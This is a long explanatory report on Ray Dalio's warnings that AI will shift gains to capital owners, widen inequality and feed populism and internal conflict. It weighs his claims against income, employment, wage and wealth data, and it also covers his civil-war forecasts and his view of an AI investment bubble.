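# Ray Dalio on AI, job displacement, inequality and the risk of internal conflict

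## What did Dalio's 2019 essay say was wrong with capitalism?

Ray Dalio is an American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. He warns that artificial intelligence will raise productivity while most of the gains go to owners of capital and a small group of highly skilled workers. He expects the resulting inequality to feed populism and internal conflict unless countries share those gains. The warning extends an argument about American capitalism that he published in April 2019.

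Dalio describes himself as a "global macro" investor, someone who bets on whole economies, whereas most investors pick companies. He stepped down as chief executive of Bridgewater in 2017, as Hedgeweek reported, and gave up his voting rights on 30 September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). He had sold his last shares and left the board by the end of July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm* (2025).

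In April 2019, Dalio posted *Why and How Capitalism Needs to Be Reformed* on LinkedIn and on his website, Economic Principles, in two parts on consecutive days. He was still co-chief investment officer of a firm with about $160 billion under management, according to Business Insider's *Hedge fund billionaire Ray Dalio says the current state of capitalism poses*. In the essay, he calls capitalism "fundamentally sound" and credits his own rise to a good public school, government student loans and a fair job market. He complains that most Americans no longer get those things. He describes a wealth gap, the difference in what households own, and an opportunity gap, the difference in their chances of good care, schooling and work. He treats the opportunity gap as both a cause and a result of the wealth gap.

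### The top 40% and the bottom 60%

Dalio divides Americans into the top 40% and the bottom 60% of earners. The division comes from *Our Biggest Economic, Social, and Political Issue* (Dalio, Kryger and colleagues, 2017), a note sent to Bridgewater's clients a year and a half earlier. Dalio and his colleagues divided earners this way because averages mislead when incomes are very unequal. A few enormous incomes pull the average up, so an economy can look healthy while the middle household's income does not grow. They feared that this would lead the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to misjudge the economy. They chose the bottom 60% because it is a majority whose circumstances most people in the top 40% do not see. Bridgewater had finer breakdowns but merged them for simplicity.

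These are the main figures in the essay, as Dalio gave them in 2019:

- Prime-age workers in the bottom 60% had seen no growth in real (inflation-adjusted) income since 1980, while the incomes of the top 10% had doubled and those of the top 1% had tripled.
- The share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents had fallen from 90% in 1970 to 50%.
- The top 1% owned more than the bottom 90% combined, a gap that Dalio likened to that of 1935–40.
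- The average household in the top 40% had more than ten times the wealth of the average household in the bottom 60%, up from six times in 1980.
- The odds that someone in the poorest fifth would reach the middle fifth or higher within ten years had dropped from about 23% in 1990 to 14% in 2011.

The 40/60 line groups the top 1%, whose share of wealth is growing, with a much larger group whose share is shrinking. People's Policy Project (2017), a left-wing think tank, pointed this out within weeks of the client note. Using the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, it showed that the wealth of the top 40%, excluding the top 1%, had recently grown more slowly than the national average. Its table does support Dalio's ratio. Average wealth in the top 40% was 5.8 times that of the bottom 60% in 1989 and 10.6 times in 2016.

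### Four causes and a loop

Dalio thinks of the economy as a machine, and he blames its bad results on four features of how it now runs rather than on greedy rich people or lazy poor people.

The first force is technology. Firms seeking profit invent and buy machines and software that replace workers, which benefits the inventors and owners and hurts the people replaced. Dalio expected this to speed up over the next several years and added that "there is no plan to deal with it well." The second is production abroad. Companies moved work to countries with cheaper labour, which raised their profits and cut American workers' incomes, though Dalio acknowledged that American shoppers got cheaper goods. He blamed both forces for a fall in the labour share, which here means the part of company revenue paid to workers relative to the part kept as profit.

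His third cause is the central banks. After the 2008 crisis they created money to buy financial assets, which Dalio considers necessary. But the purchases pushed up asset prices, which benefited only people who already owned assets. The sellers tended to spend the money on more assets rather than on goods and services. Lenders compete to fund people who have money and avoid people who don't, so money is, in Dalio's phrase, "clogged at the top."

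The fourth cause is the way politicians budget. They count what a school programme costs this year and ignore both what it returns over a child's lifetime and what a badly educated adult costs later. Dalio faults conservatives for refusing to spend and liberals for borrowing without earning enough on the money to service the debt.

Dalio worries most that these causes reinforce one another. Companies profit by cutting what he calls "people costs", which leaves a large part of the population with a smaller share of income. Richer households then have more of the spending power, so firms focus more on what those households want and less on care and education for poor children. Those children grow up less productive, earn little, and live in places that can't fund good schools for the next generation.

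School funding is the most concrete part of this loop. About 45% of US school funding came from local government, mostly through property taxes, and only about 8% from the federal government, so schools in richer towns had more money. Pupils in poorer neighbourhoods got about $1,000 a year less in state and local money, although the federal funding formula puts the cost of educating them to the same standard 40% higher. Families in the top 40% spent almost five times as much on their children's education as families in the bottom 60%.

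Much of Dalio's evidence for the loop is correlational. Across Connecticut's school districts, for instance, a child poverty rate one percentage point higher goes with a graduation rate about one point lower, but poor districts differ from rich ones in many ways besides their schools. He also cites two stronger pieces of evidence. Among children who gained access to food stamps before the age of five, high school graduation rates rose by an estimated 18%. Research in his endnotes compares children in 28 states that reformed school finance between 1971 and 2010 with similar children whom the reforms did not reach. Both support the link from resources in childhood to results in adulthood, but not the earlier step from cheaper labour to worse schools, which Dalio asserts without measuring.

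Dalio gives even less support for the causes at the top of the list. He charts profits and pay as shares of corporate revenue back to 1929, but he does not try to separate the effect of technology from that of trade. In the 2017 note, Bridgewater's researchers had listed both among the reasons for weak wages but declined to discuss them in depth.

On central banks the wealth table from People's Policy Project gives partial support. The ratio between the two groups did widen faster after 2007, from 7.8 to 10.6 in nine years. Yet the wealth of the top 40% rose by only 12% over that time, while that of the bottom 60% fell by 18%. Roughly two-thirds of the widening therefore came from losses at the bottom, which is not the mechanism Dalio describes. (The top might have lost a good deal too if the central banks had done nothing. The table can't settle that.)

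Neither the original two-part essay nor the final version on Economic Principles contains the words "artificial intelligence", "AI", "automation" or "robot". Dalio writes only of "new technologies that replace people", although he had already told a television interviewer in September 2017 that AI would replace almost half of all jobs within two decades, according to Fox Business' *Artificial intelligence may replace 40% of all jobs*. The essay treats labour-saving technology in general as one of four causes, and he later fitted AI into that account.

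### Did the bottom 60% really stand still?

The claim about stagnant incomes depends on what counts as income. Dalio's line for the bottom 60% comes from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that counts mainly cash income before tax. The doubling and tripling at the top come from the *World Inequality Report 2018*, whose US figures distribute all national income, including income that nobody receives in cash. Comparing the two exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Dalio's own charts of Census data show a milder picture than his headline claim. Since 1970, average income had grown by 0.5% a year in the middle fifth and 0.3% a year in the two fifths below it. After 2000, it was close to flat in the middle and falling at the bottom.

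Counting taxes and government benefits makes a bigger difference. The Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with economic estimates, counts both in *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). It found that average income grew in every fifth of the population between 1979 and 2022. Watson and Kraschel, of the Tax Foundation, put the after-tax gain in that data at 100% for the bottom fifth and 65% for the middle three fifths. The middle group's gain works out to slow growth of about 1.2% a year.

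Health care accounts for much of the gain at the bottom. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and its companion programme for children were worth 9% of the bottom fifth's pre-transfer income in 1979 and 48% in 2022. A family can't pay rent with Medicaid, so Dalio's version may be closer to how those decades felt. His measure also covers only households aged 35 to 64, while the budget office's includes pensioners. Still, "no real income growth" is wrong as a description of living standards. Dalio knew of the problem. In the 2017 note, the Bridgewater team conceded that every fifth had gained until 2008 once taxes and benefits, especially medical benefits, were counted. He linked to the note in the essay but left this out.

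The figure on children and parents needs a smaller correction. The 50% refers to people born in 1980, who turned 30 in about 2010, just after a deep recession, so the figure was nearly a decade old when Dalio wrote "today".

### The dispute over the top 1%

Economists disagree much more sharply about the top of the income distribution. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose work supplies the US income figures in the database Dalio used, find a large rise in the top 1%'s share of income. Gerald Auten, of the US Treasury, and David Splinter, a tax economist, find a small one. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) reports in its abstract that rising transfers and more progressive taxes left top income shares after tax little changed, and that real incomes rose for every group.

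| Estimate | Top 1% share before tax | Rise in after-tax share since 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional Budget Office | 18% (2022) | 7 points, from 7% to 14% |
| Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 19.0% (2019) | 6.6 points |
| Auten and Splinter | 13.8% (2019) | 1.4 points |

Both teams accept that income reported on tax returns has become far more concentrated. But that income came to only 58% of national income in 2019. The rest includes untaxed business profits, pension fund earnings, employer health insurance and income that people hide, and researchers have to decide who receives it. In their latest reply, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), *Income Inequality in the United States*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose that reported income totals Y, that researchers add unreported income totalling S, and that a fraction *f* of the addition goes to the top 1%. Then:

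new top share = old top share × Y/(Y + S) + *f* × S/(Y + S)

Adding the missing income raises measured inequality only if the top group's share of that income, *f*, is larger than the group's old share of total income. So the disagreement is about the value of *f* for each kind of missing income.

The biggest single item in dispute comes from an obscure US tax rule that lets business partnerships write off equipment and buildings much faster than they wear out. This makes their taxable profit smaller than their real profit, and in 2019 the difference came to 2.2% of national income. Piketty and his co-authors assign 65% of that amount to the top 1%, because rich people own most partnerships. Auten and Splinter's method assigns the top 1% 11%, because it spreads most of the money among sole proprietors such as ride-share drivers. The choice of method changes the top 1%'s share of national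 income by 1.2 points. Piketty and his co-authors calculate that this and five similar choices explain three-quarters of the disagreement over the rise in pretax shares.

Auten and Splinter argue that marriage has declined among poorer Americans, which spreads their income over more households and makes the top look richer. They correct for this by ranking individuals, according to The Economist's *Why economists are at war over inequality*. Splinter answered an earlier round of criticism in a note for Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He wrote that his opponents assign about half of under-reported business income to the top 1%, whereas a study of audits put only 5% of all under-reporting there when it ranked people by declared income. Many of the worst under-reporters declare a loss, so they don't rank as rich. He added that other reasonable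 assumptions barely change his result. The 2026 reply is that tax evasion explains only 5% of the disagreement about the trend, and that the audits mostly didn't examine partnerships.

Piketty and his co-authors seem to have the better case on partnerships. National accounts and tax totals show that essentially all of the excess write-offs belong to partnerships, so it is hard to see why sole proprietors should get the income. Other differences are matters of definition. Auten and Splinter allocate half of government spending on things like defence and roads equally per person, about $4,500 each in 2019, a choice nobody can prove right or wrong. Clarke and Kopczuk, who belong to neither team, stress in *Measuring Income Inequality* (2025) how contestable such allocations are. The budget office's series, which uses a narrower definition of income than either team, shows a rise close to the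 larger estimate. A substantial increase since 1979 looks more likely than no change, though its exact size remains uncertain.

If Auten and Splinter were right, Dalio's claims that top incomes have tripled and that the income gap is "about as high as ever" would not hold. His claim about the wealth gap would still stand, because Splinter describes his own estimates as "broadly consistent with increasing top wealth shares", and the tenfold ratio between Dalio's two groups comes from a survey of what households own. Dalio's figures on children out-earning their parents and on the division of company revenue between profits and pay also come from separate data. His claim that the bottom 60% has stagnated is doubtful whichever team is right, because it leaves out taxes and benefits.

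## Who does Dalio expect to gain and lose from AI, and what do the data show?

In 2019 Dalio complained about technology that replaces workers but said little about which technology or which workers. Since 2023 he has been more specific about AI, mostly in interviews and at conferences, and his emphasis has shifted during that time.

### Dalio's claims from 2023 to 2026

Dalio was fairly hopeful at first. In September 2023 he told the Milken Institute's Asia Summit that AI's effect on productivity "could be mind-blowing" and that, "if it's managed well", people might work a three-day week (Taylor, 2023, *Billionaire investor Ray Dalio says the AI transformation could create a 3-day workweek*). But he also expected some workers to become little or no use in the new economy while others carried on as before, with "big, huge wealth implications". Somebody would have to decide how to share the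 gains, and he doubted that American politics could manage it.

Two years later he talked more about losers. On the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* in September 2025, he predicted "a limited number of winners and a bunch of losers", with the top 1% to 10% "benefiting a lot", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). In the interview's best-known exchange, the host, Steven Bartlett, asked why anyone would need lawyers, accountants and many medical staff once a humanoid robot was smarter than all of us. Dalio answered that "we will not need a lot of those jobs". He was agreeing with a hypothetical about robots that don't exist yet, and he did not pick out those professions himself or give a date. The next day, *Ray Dalio calls for wealth 'redistribution policy'*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2025), attributed both the question and the answer to Dalio, along with the phrase "crazy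 boom", which was also Bartlett's. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the article's first draft.

In October 2025, at a Fortune conference in Riyadh, Dalio described an AI world in which about 3 million people lead, with another 5% or 10% of the population around them, and everyone else depends on that group. He contrasted them with the bottom 60%, whom he called unproductive (Pringle, 2025, *Ray Dalio says America is developing a 'dependency' on the top 1%*). The 3 million is about 1% of the US population, not a count of people who work in AI. A month earlier, Dalio had used the same figure for Americans who were doing extremely well in general.

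Dalio returned to Bartlett's podcast on 30 July 2026. 董's *达利欧重大判断*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, translates his remarks. Dalio said that workers' share of company revenue is falling while owners' share is rising. He compared AI to the tractor, which replaced human muscle, and said AI is replacing thought and reasoning. In his view, anyone in a pure "thinking job" therefore risks replacement, and the safe place is among the few percent to 10% of people who use AI at the frontier.

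Dalio's most recent statement is a World Economic Forum video from September 2026. Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, summarized his view as being that optimists and pessimists are both correct. Some of the pessimists in her article expect the end of humanity, but the words she quotes from Dalio do not endorse that view. His pessimism is about an investment bubble and the distribution of wealth. He also put the point about distribution more mildly than before, saying that many people are benefiting from AI but "most people are not benefiting adequately".

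### Are skilled professionals winners or losers?

Highly skilled people are among the 10% who gain, but they are often the same people who think for a living and may lose their jobs.

The two claims are consistent if AI creates both winners and losers within each profession. Dalio told Bartlett in 2025 that AI is "truly fantastic" for someone who is working with it and controlling it, because it multiplies what one person can do. He made the same distinction in 2026 when he advised joining the small group at the frontier. A law partner who wins clients and has AI do the drafting would gain, while an associate whose job is the drafting would lose. On this reading, whether people gain depends on whether they direct the software or sell work that it can do more cheaply, not on their credentials.

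This advantage lasts only as long as AI needs directing. Dalio also said in 2025 that "our best thinking may be totally replaced". If that happened, skilled users would lose their advantage too, and most of the gains would go to whoever owned the software and the firms using it. Dalio's account therefore suggests that the owners' gains may last longer than those of skilled users.

### An invented example

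An invented example helps show what these claims depend on. A firm has revenue of 100 and pays 60 in wages and 30 in other costs, leaving a profit of 10. It then spends 5 on software that replaces 20 in wages. Later, its competitors buy the same software, and competition forces prices down by 10%. In this example, the firm sells the same quantity throughout.

| | Before | With the software | After the price cut |
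| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Software | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 60% | 40% | 44% |

Before prices fall, the workers have lost 20, the owners have gained 15 and the software company has taken in 5, which is the outcome Dalio describes. Competition then lowers prices, moving 10 from the owners to customers. This leaves the owners with a gain of only 5, but the wage share barely recovers. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that owners are keeping the gains, because customers may have received some of them.

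The displaced workers' losses also depend on who owns the firm. If they owned half of it, they would get back 7.5 of their lost 20 before the price cut and 2.5 after it.

The third thing is what happens to those workers next. So far the gains and losses in the example add up to zero: 20 lost by workers, and 20 spread among owners, buyers and the software company. Society comes out ahead only when the displaced workers produce something else. If they find jobs that pay 15 in total, they are still 5 worse off, but everyone together is 15 better off. If they find nothing, AI has only moved money around. (Lower prices might also bring in more customers, in which case the firm would need some of its staff back.)

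### Has AI cost people their jobs?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The Stanford researchers use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They find no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

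Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

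Experienced people in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, so the data don't show a world that doesn't need lawyers and accountants. They do fit the idea that AI divides workers within each profession. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford team's summary of the new results, distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a separate study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum similarly found that firms adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023.

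*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on AI as the cause. The paper uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely people in each broad occupation were to be out of work. Office and computer workers normally face a much lower risk than, say, builders. That advantage started to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off afterwards. The change tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. A model without interest rates showed a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but adding rates almost eliminated it.

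Insurance claims don't include graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and his colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before late 2022.

The Stanford team had already answered the point about interest rates in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They argued that rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Their August data strengthen this reply, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

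Higher interest rates and a correction after pandemic-era overhiring probably started the decline. But they don't explain well why the gap was still growing in mid-2026, a period the LinkedIn and insurance data don't cover. AI is the most likely cause of the later part of the decline, but nobody has established how large that part is.

Broader figures also suggest that any damage to employment from AI comes through reduced hiring. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The study attributes the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big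 thing* (2026), an earlier summary of Axios reporting, lists overhiring and streamlining as well as automation as reasons office employers have shed jobs since late 2022 while their output grew.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has displaced, since executives can cite AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound better. Frank and colleagues discuss this practice as "AI washing". Unemployment also gives little sign of mass displacement. The Burning Glass Institute summary described unemployment as low in February 2026, and in November Irwin and Brown suggested that AI may be slowing hiring instead.

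Low unemployment doesn't mean that people found equally good work. Gioino (2026) reported in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* that graduates who studied for AI-exposed careers have been taking lower-paid jobs in shops and restaurants. The consultancy McKinsey expects this problem to grow. In its report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) forecast that over the next decade the US could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. They also expect more than 70% of job losses to be in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail, which is a different group from the professionals Bartlett asked about.

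### Are owners taking a larger share?

Dalio's claim about company revenue is plausible. US profit margins are near all-time highs, according to a Citi Wealth economist whom Pringle quotes, which would suggest that competition has not yet forced companies to pass most of the gains on to buyers. But high margins are weak evidence about AI's effects, because margins can rise for reasons unrelated to software, and Dalio was already describing a falling labour share in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

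*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, offers a more direct test and concludes that pay has fallen behind in the jobs where people use AI most. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The fall was 10.7% for the bottom quarter of earners, while top earners showed no significant effect. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are keeping the productivity gains by holding down pay.

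The wage slowdown may have begun before AI, which would make it weaker support for Dalio. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which uses a different measure of exposure, also finds slower wage growth in exposed occupations, but it finds that they were already lagging between 2015 and 2019. Part of the reason is probably that exposed jobs tend to pay more, so the same raise in dollars is a smaller percentage. The Stanford team finds that employment has adjusted but base pay has not, and Frank and his colleagues cite Danish data in which chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings. The evidence that AI has shifted income from workers to owners is weak so far.

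It is much clearer who would benefit if it did. In the second quarter of 2026, the bottom half of US households held $0.37 trillion in shares and mutual funds, and the top 0.1% held $16.15 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures that Pringle reports. If both groups held similar shares, the top 0.1% would gain about $44 from a rising market for every $1 the bottom half gained. The Fed records workplace pensions separately, so the bottom half's real stake is somewhat larger. Between 2020 and 2025, the total wealth of the bottom half grew by a little over $2 trillion and that of the top 0.1% by about $10 trillion, based on the figures in Pringle's 2025 article. Very few displaced workers are like the ones in the example who own half of the firm.

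### Does AI help weaker workers catch up?

Some research seems to contradict Dalio. In several studies, AI helped the least skilled workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among novices and very little change among the best. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% faster and did better work, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed.

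These results concern differences between workers who have a job, but Dalio's main claim is about the division between workers and owners, which such studies don't measure. In the invented firm, the software could make all the remaining staff equally productive and equally well paid, and wages would still fall from 60% of revenue to 40%. Employers might pay a more productive novice more, or they might hire fewer novices because each one gets more done. The payroll data on young workers look more like the second outcome. Inexperienced people gain most from AI in the studies but appear to be losing most from it in the job market. The studies could not have detected that loss, because everyone in them already had the work.

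### Do 60% of Americans read below a sixth-grade level?

Dalio says the bottom 60% can't keep up because 60% of Americans read below a sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12), a claim he made in both September and October 2025. The nearest published figure, from the National Literacy Institute, is 54% of adults, as Pringle noted when she reported the claim. So a majority may well read below that level, but 60% looks like an exaggeration.

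More seriously, Dalio treats the bottom 60% by income and people who read poorly as the same group. The two overlap, but plenty of people on low incomes read well, so the literacy figure isn't enough to conclude that the whole bottom 60% is unproductive.

So far, AI seems to have most clearly hurt young people starting out in office jobs, many of them graduates. A Wall Street Journal headline from September 2026, listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, described one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees. Apollo's wage figures and McKinsey's forecast both suggest that lower-paid workers could still be hurt most. For now, though, the employment data fit Dalio's warning about "thinking jobs" better than his view of a bottom 60% left behind by AI.

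## Why does Dalio expect a wider gap to end in internal conflict?

Dalio worked out his view of inequality and conflict before he said much about AI. In the 2019 essay on Economic Principles, he stated the principle that when people who share a budget live in very different economic conditions and a downturn comes, "there is a high risk of bad conflict." He compared the American wealth gap with that of the late 1930s partly because of the conflicts that followed.

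The shared budget matters because a downturn forces a government to decide who pays. Dalio makes this argument in *The Coming Great Conflict*, a 2024 essay for Time that reprints part of his 2021 book *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order*. In his account, the poor can't pay, so governments turn to the rich, who often move away, which worsens the budget. Voters who have lost faith in the system choose leaders of the left or right who promise to fight for them. These leaders treat compromise as weakness, and the government stalls. In the worst cases, people stop accepting votes and court rulings and continue the struggle outside the rules.

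### The 14 populists

The middle step in this chain comes from *Populism* (Dalio, Kryger and colleagues, 2017), a study that Bridgewater sent to clients in March of that year. It profiles 14 leaders in 10 countries, from Andrew Jackson in the 1830s to Hugo Chávez, and includes a chapter on Japan in the 1930s. It also estimates the vote share of anti-establishment parties in seven rich countries since 1900, and puts the latest share at the highest since the late 1930s.

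They describe a common pattern in which the economy is weak, the elite recovers first, politicians squabble, and a majority feels that outsiders threaten its way of life. Populists who do well in elections then refuse to join coalitions or support the government's policies. This worsens the deadlock they campaigned against, which wins them more votes.

Dalio was more cautious in the study than in his later summaries of it. He and his co-authors wrote that they were "not experts in politics", that their index was rough, and that they couldn't tell how much of the misery of the 1930s came from debt crises and how much from populist policies. They expected today's populists to be less extreme, partly because democratic institutions now have a longer history.

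The 14 cases also ended very differently. Democracy outlasted at least eight of these leaders, including Franklin Roosevelt, Huey Long and New Zealand's Robert Muldoon. The British fascist Oswald Mosley is the most awkward case for Dalio. The study's tables score leaders on nine features, made up of three conditions of the time (a very weak economy, high inequality and political paralysis) and six policies. Mosley has all nine, as do Hitler and Mussolini, yet he never took power and Britain stayed a democracy, so something outside the table made the difference. Dalio and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that countries with the weakest democratic norms or shortest democratic history were quickest to turn to dictatorship. That would make the United States safer than most countries.

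### The Big Cycle

In the 2021 book, Dalio fits populism into a larger theory. He holds that monetary, political and international orders rise and break down in a "Big Cycle" of roughly 80 years, driven by five forces: debt and money, internal conflict, conflict between countries, acts of nature, and technology. AI falls under technology, but it matters to Dalio mainly because of its effects on debt and internal conflict.

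*Delving into the Six Stages of the Internal Cycle* (Dalio, 2020) divides the cycle within a country into six stages and compares them to the stages of a disease. Leaders build a new order in Stages 1 and 2. Stage 3 brings peace and prosperity, and Stage 4 brings excess. In Stage 5, finances are bad and conflict is intense. Stage 6 is civil war or revolution.

In Dalio's theory, a "classic toxic mix" of heavy debts, large gaps in income, wealth and values, and a severe economic shock pushes a country towards Stage 6. He studied more than 50 civil wars and revolutions and concluded that the most reliable warning sign is a bankrupt government combined with big wealth gaps. A wealth gap alone therefore isn't enough. A government that can still borrow can rescue people, as the United States did in 2008, but he doubts that it could do so again. Fortune (2026) reported that he said of the federal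 debt in June 2026, "We're past the point of no return", and that Washington was spending about $7 trillion a year against $5 trillion in revenue.

In March, Dalio (2026) placed the United States in Stage 5 in *I've studied 500 years of history*. He wrote that the cycle lasts about 75 years, "give or take about 30." Counting from 1945, when he thinks the present order began, it would end between about 1990 and 2050. That range is too wide to help much in predicting when a breakdown might come, so the diagnosis depends almost entirely on the symptoms.

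### What has Dalio meant by "civil war"?

Dalio has warned of civil war repeatedly, sometimes with odds attached:

- When he wrote the book in 2020, he put the chance of "a type of civil war" at about one in three, as he recalled in the Time essay. The interviewer in Next Big Idea Club's *Why Ray Dalio Thinks We May Be Headed for Civil War* gave the figure as 30% within a decade.
- In February 2022 he gave no odds but hoped that the midterm elections would pass without a fight over the rules, according to Fortune (2022).
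- In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that the chance was 35% to 40%, as Fortune (2024) reported. He had in mind people moving to states that share their politics and refusing to obey federal rules, according to Canam Bullion's *Ray Dalio believes there’s a 35% or even 40% chance*.
- Later in 2024, while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, he raised the risk in the Time essay to "uncomfortably more than 50 percent." He included a non-violent clash between the states and a divided central government.
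- During the Los Angeles riots of June 2025, Dalio wrote that some form of civil war "doesn't have to mean people killing each other."
- In October 2025 he said that "a civil war of some sort" was already developing and would become a test of power between the two sides. Pringle (2025), in *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is headed for civil war*, reported no probability.
- In January 2026, after federal agents killed people in Minneapolis, he warned that President Trump risked "a more clear civil war", according to Angelo (2026), in *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is a ‘tinderbox’ after the Minneapolis shooting*.

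Most of these warnings don't describe a civil war in the usual sense. A 40% chance that Americans will move to like-minded states and defy Washington is alarming, but it is a very different forecast from a 40% chance of war between armies.

The loose definition also makes the forecasts hard to check. In the Time essay, Dalio was "confident" that the next year would show whether the country went over the brink, and he thought it more likely than not that democracy would not run smoothly through the election. Trump won, the Democrats conceded, and power changed hands on schedule. Dalio could still point to later disputes between the states and Washington over immigration enforcement, but he never said how serious a clash would have to be to count.

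Even Dalio's clearest marker hasn't settled which stage the United States is in. In the book he writes that people dying in the fighting "almost certainly signifies" the move to a more violent stage. He quoted this passage in January 2026 when writing about Minneapolis, and suggested the country might be entering Stage 6. Seven weeks later he still placed it in Stage 5.

### How an AI bubble could supply the downturn

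In Dalio's account, AI widens the gap by enriching the owners of a few companies while replacing workers, and the rush to invest in it could produce the economic shock. He connected the two in a November 2025 essay, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025). He expected a strong backlash that would at least change who holds wealth and at worst bring serious unrest.

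Dalio thinks bubbles come with any great new technology. In Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026), he said that companies must either spend enormous sums to win a market or risk losing it, and that "nobody can get it exactly right."

The bust depends on the difference between wealth and money. Suppose a start-up sells $50 million of shares at a price that values the company at $1 billion. Its founder may be a billionaire on paper, although investors have put in only $50 million. Other people see prices rising and borrow to buy shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, reports Dalio's example of an investor who buys a stake for $100, borrows against it, and sees its price drop to $25. If the loan was $60 (an invented figure), selling the stake leaves the investor $35 short.

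Prices drop that far because many people need cash at once. When interest rates rise, loans fall due or a tax bill arrives, people can't pay with shares, so they sell them. Falling prices reduce the value of the collateral behind other loans, so lenders lend less and more borrowers have to sell. People then cut their spending and a recession follows, according to 董's report of Dalio's July 2026 account.

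Dalio argues in the essay that bubbles burst "because the money flowing into the asset begins to dry up", not because investors lose faith in future profits. Business Today's *‘Watch out for a burst’* (2025) quotes the essay in English. Dalio's gauge, the value of US shares relative to the money supply, stood above 400%, higher than in 1929 or 2000. By August 2026 he was saying that rising interest rates and a flood of new shares usually burst a bubble. SpaceX had gone public in June in the largest listing ever, and Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to go public too.

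Dalio thinks concentrated share ownership makes the danger greater. The top 10% of Americans hold nearly 90% of shares and do about half of all consumer spending, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns*, so a crash could cut spending quickly. But a crash in AI shares would hit the rich first and narrow the wealth gap on paper, which complicates his political argument. For the poor to turn on the rich, the recession afterwards would have to hurt poorer households more. That happened after 2007, but much of the damage then came from falling house prices, and far more of the bottom 60% own homes than own many AI shares.

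Peter Oppenheimer, a Goldman Sachs strategist whom Lichtenberg quotes, sees no bubble in valuations but possibly one in earnings. In his view, prices are reasonable for today's profits, but those profits may not last. Dalio's timing has been vague. In November 2025 he put the euphoria at "about 80%" of its level before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, according to Fortune (2026), and stressed that prices could still rise a lot. By 8 October 2026 he thought the bubble was close to bursting as rates rose and technology companies' debts mounted, according to The Business Index's *Ray Dalio Says the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026).

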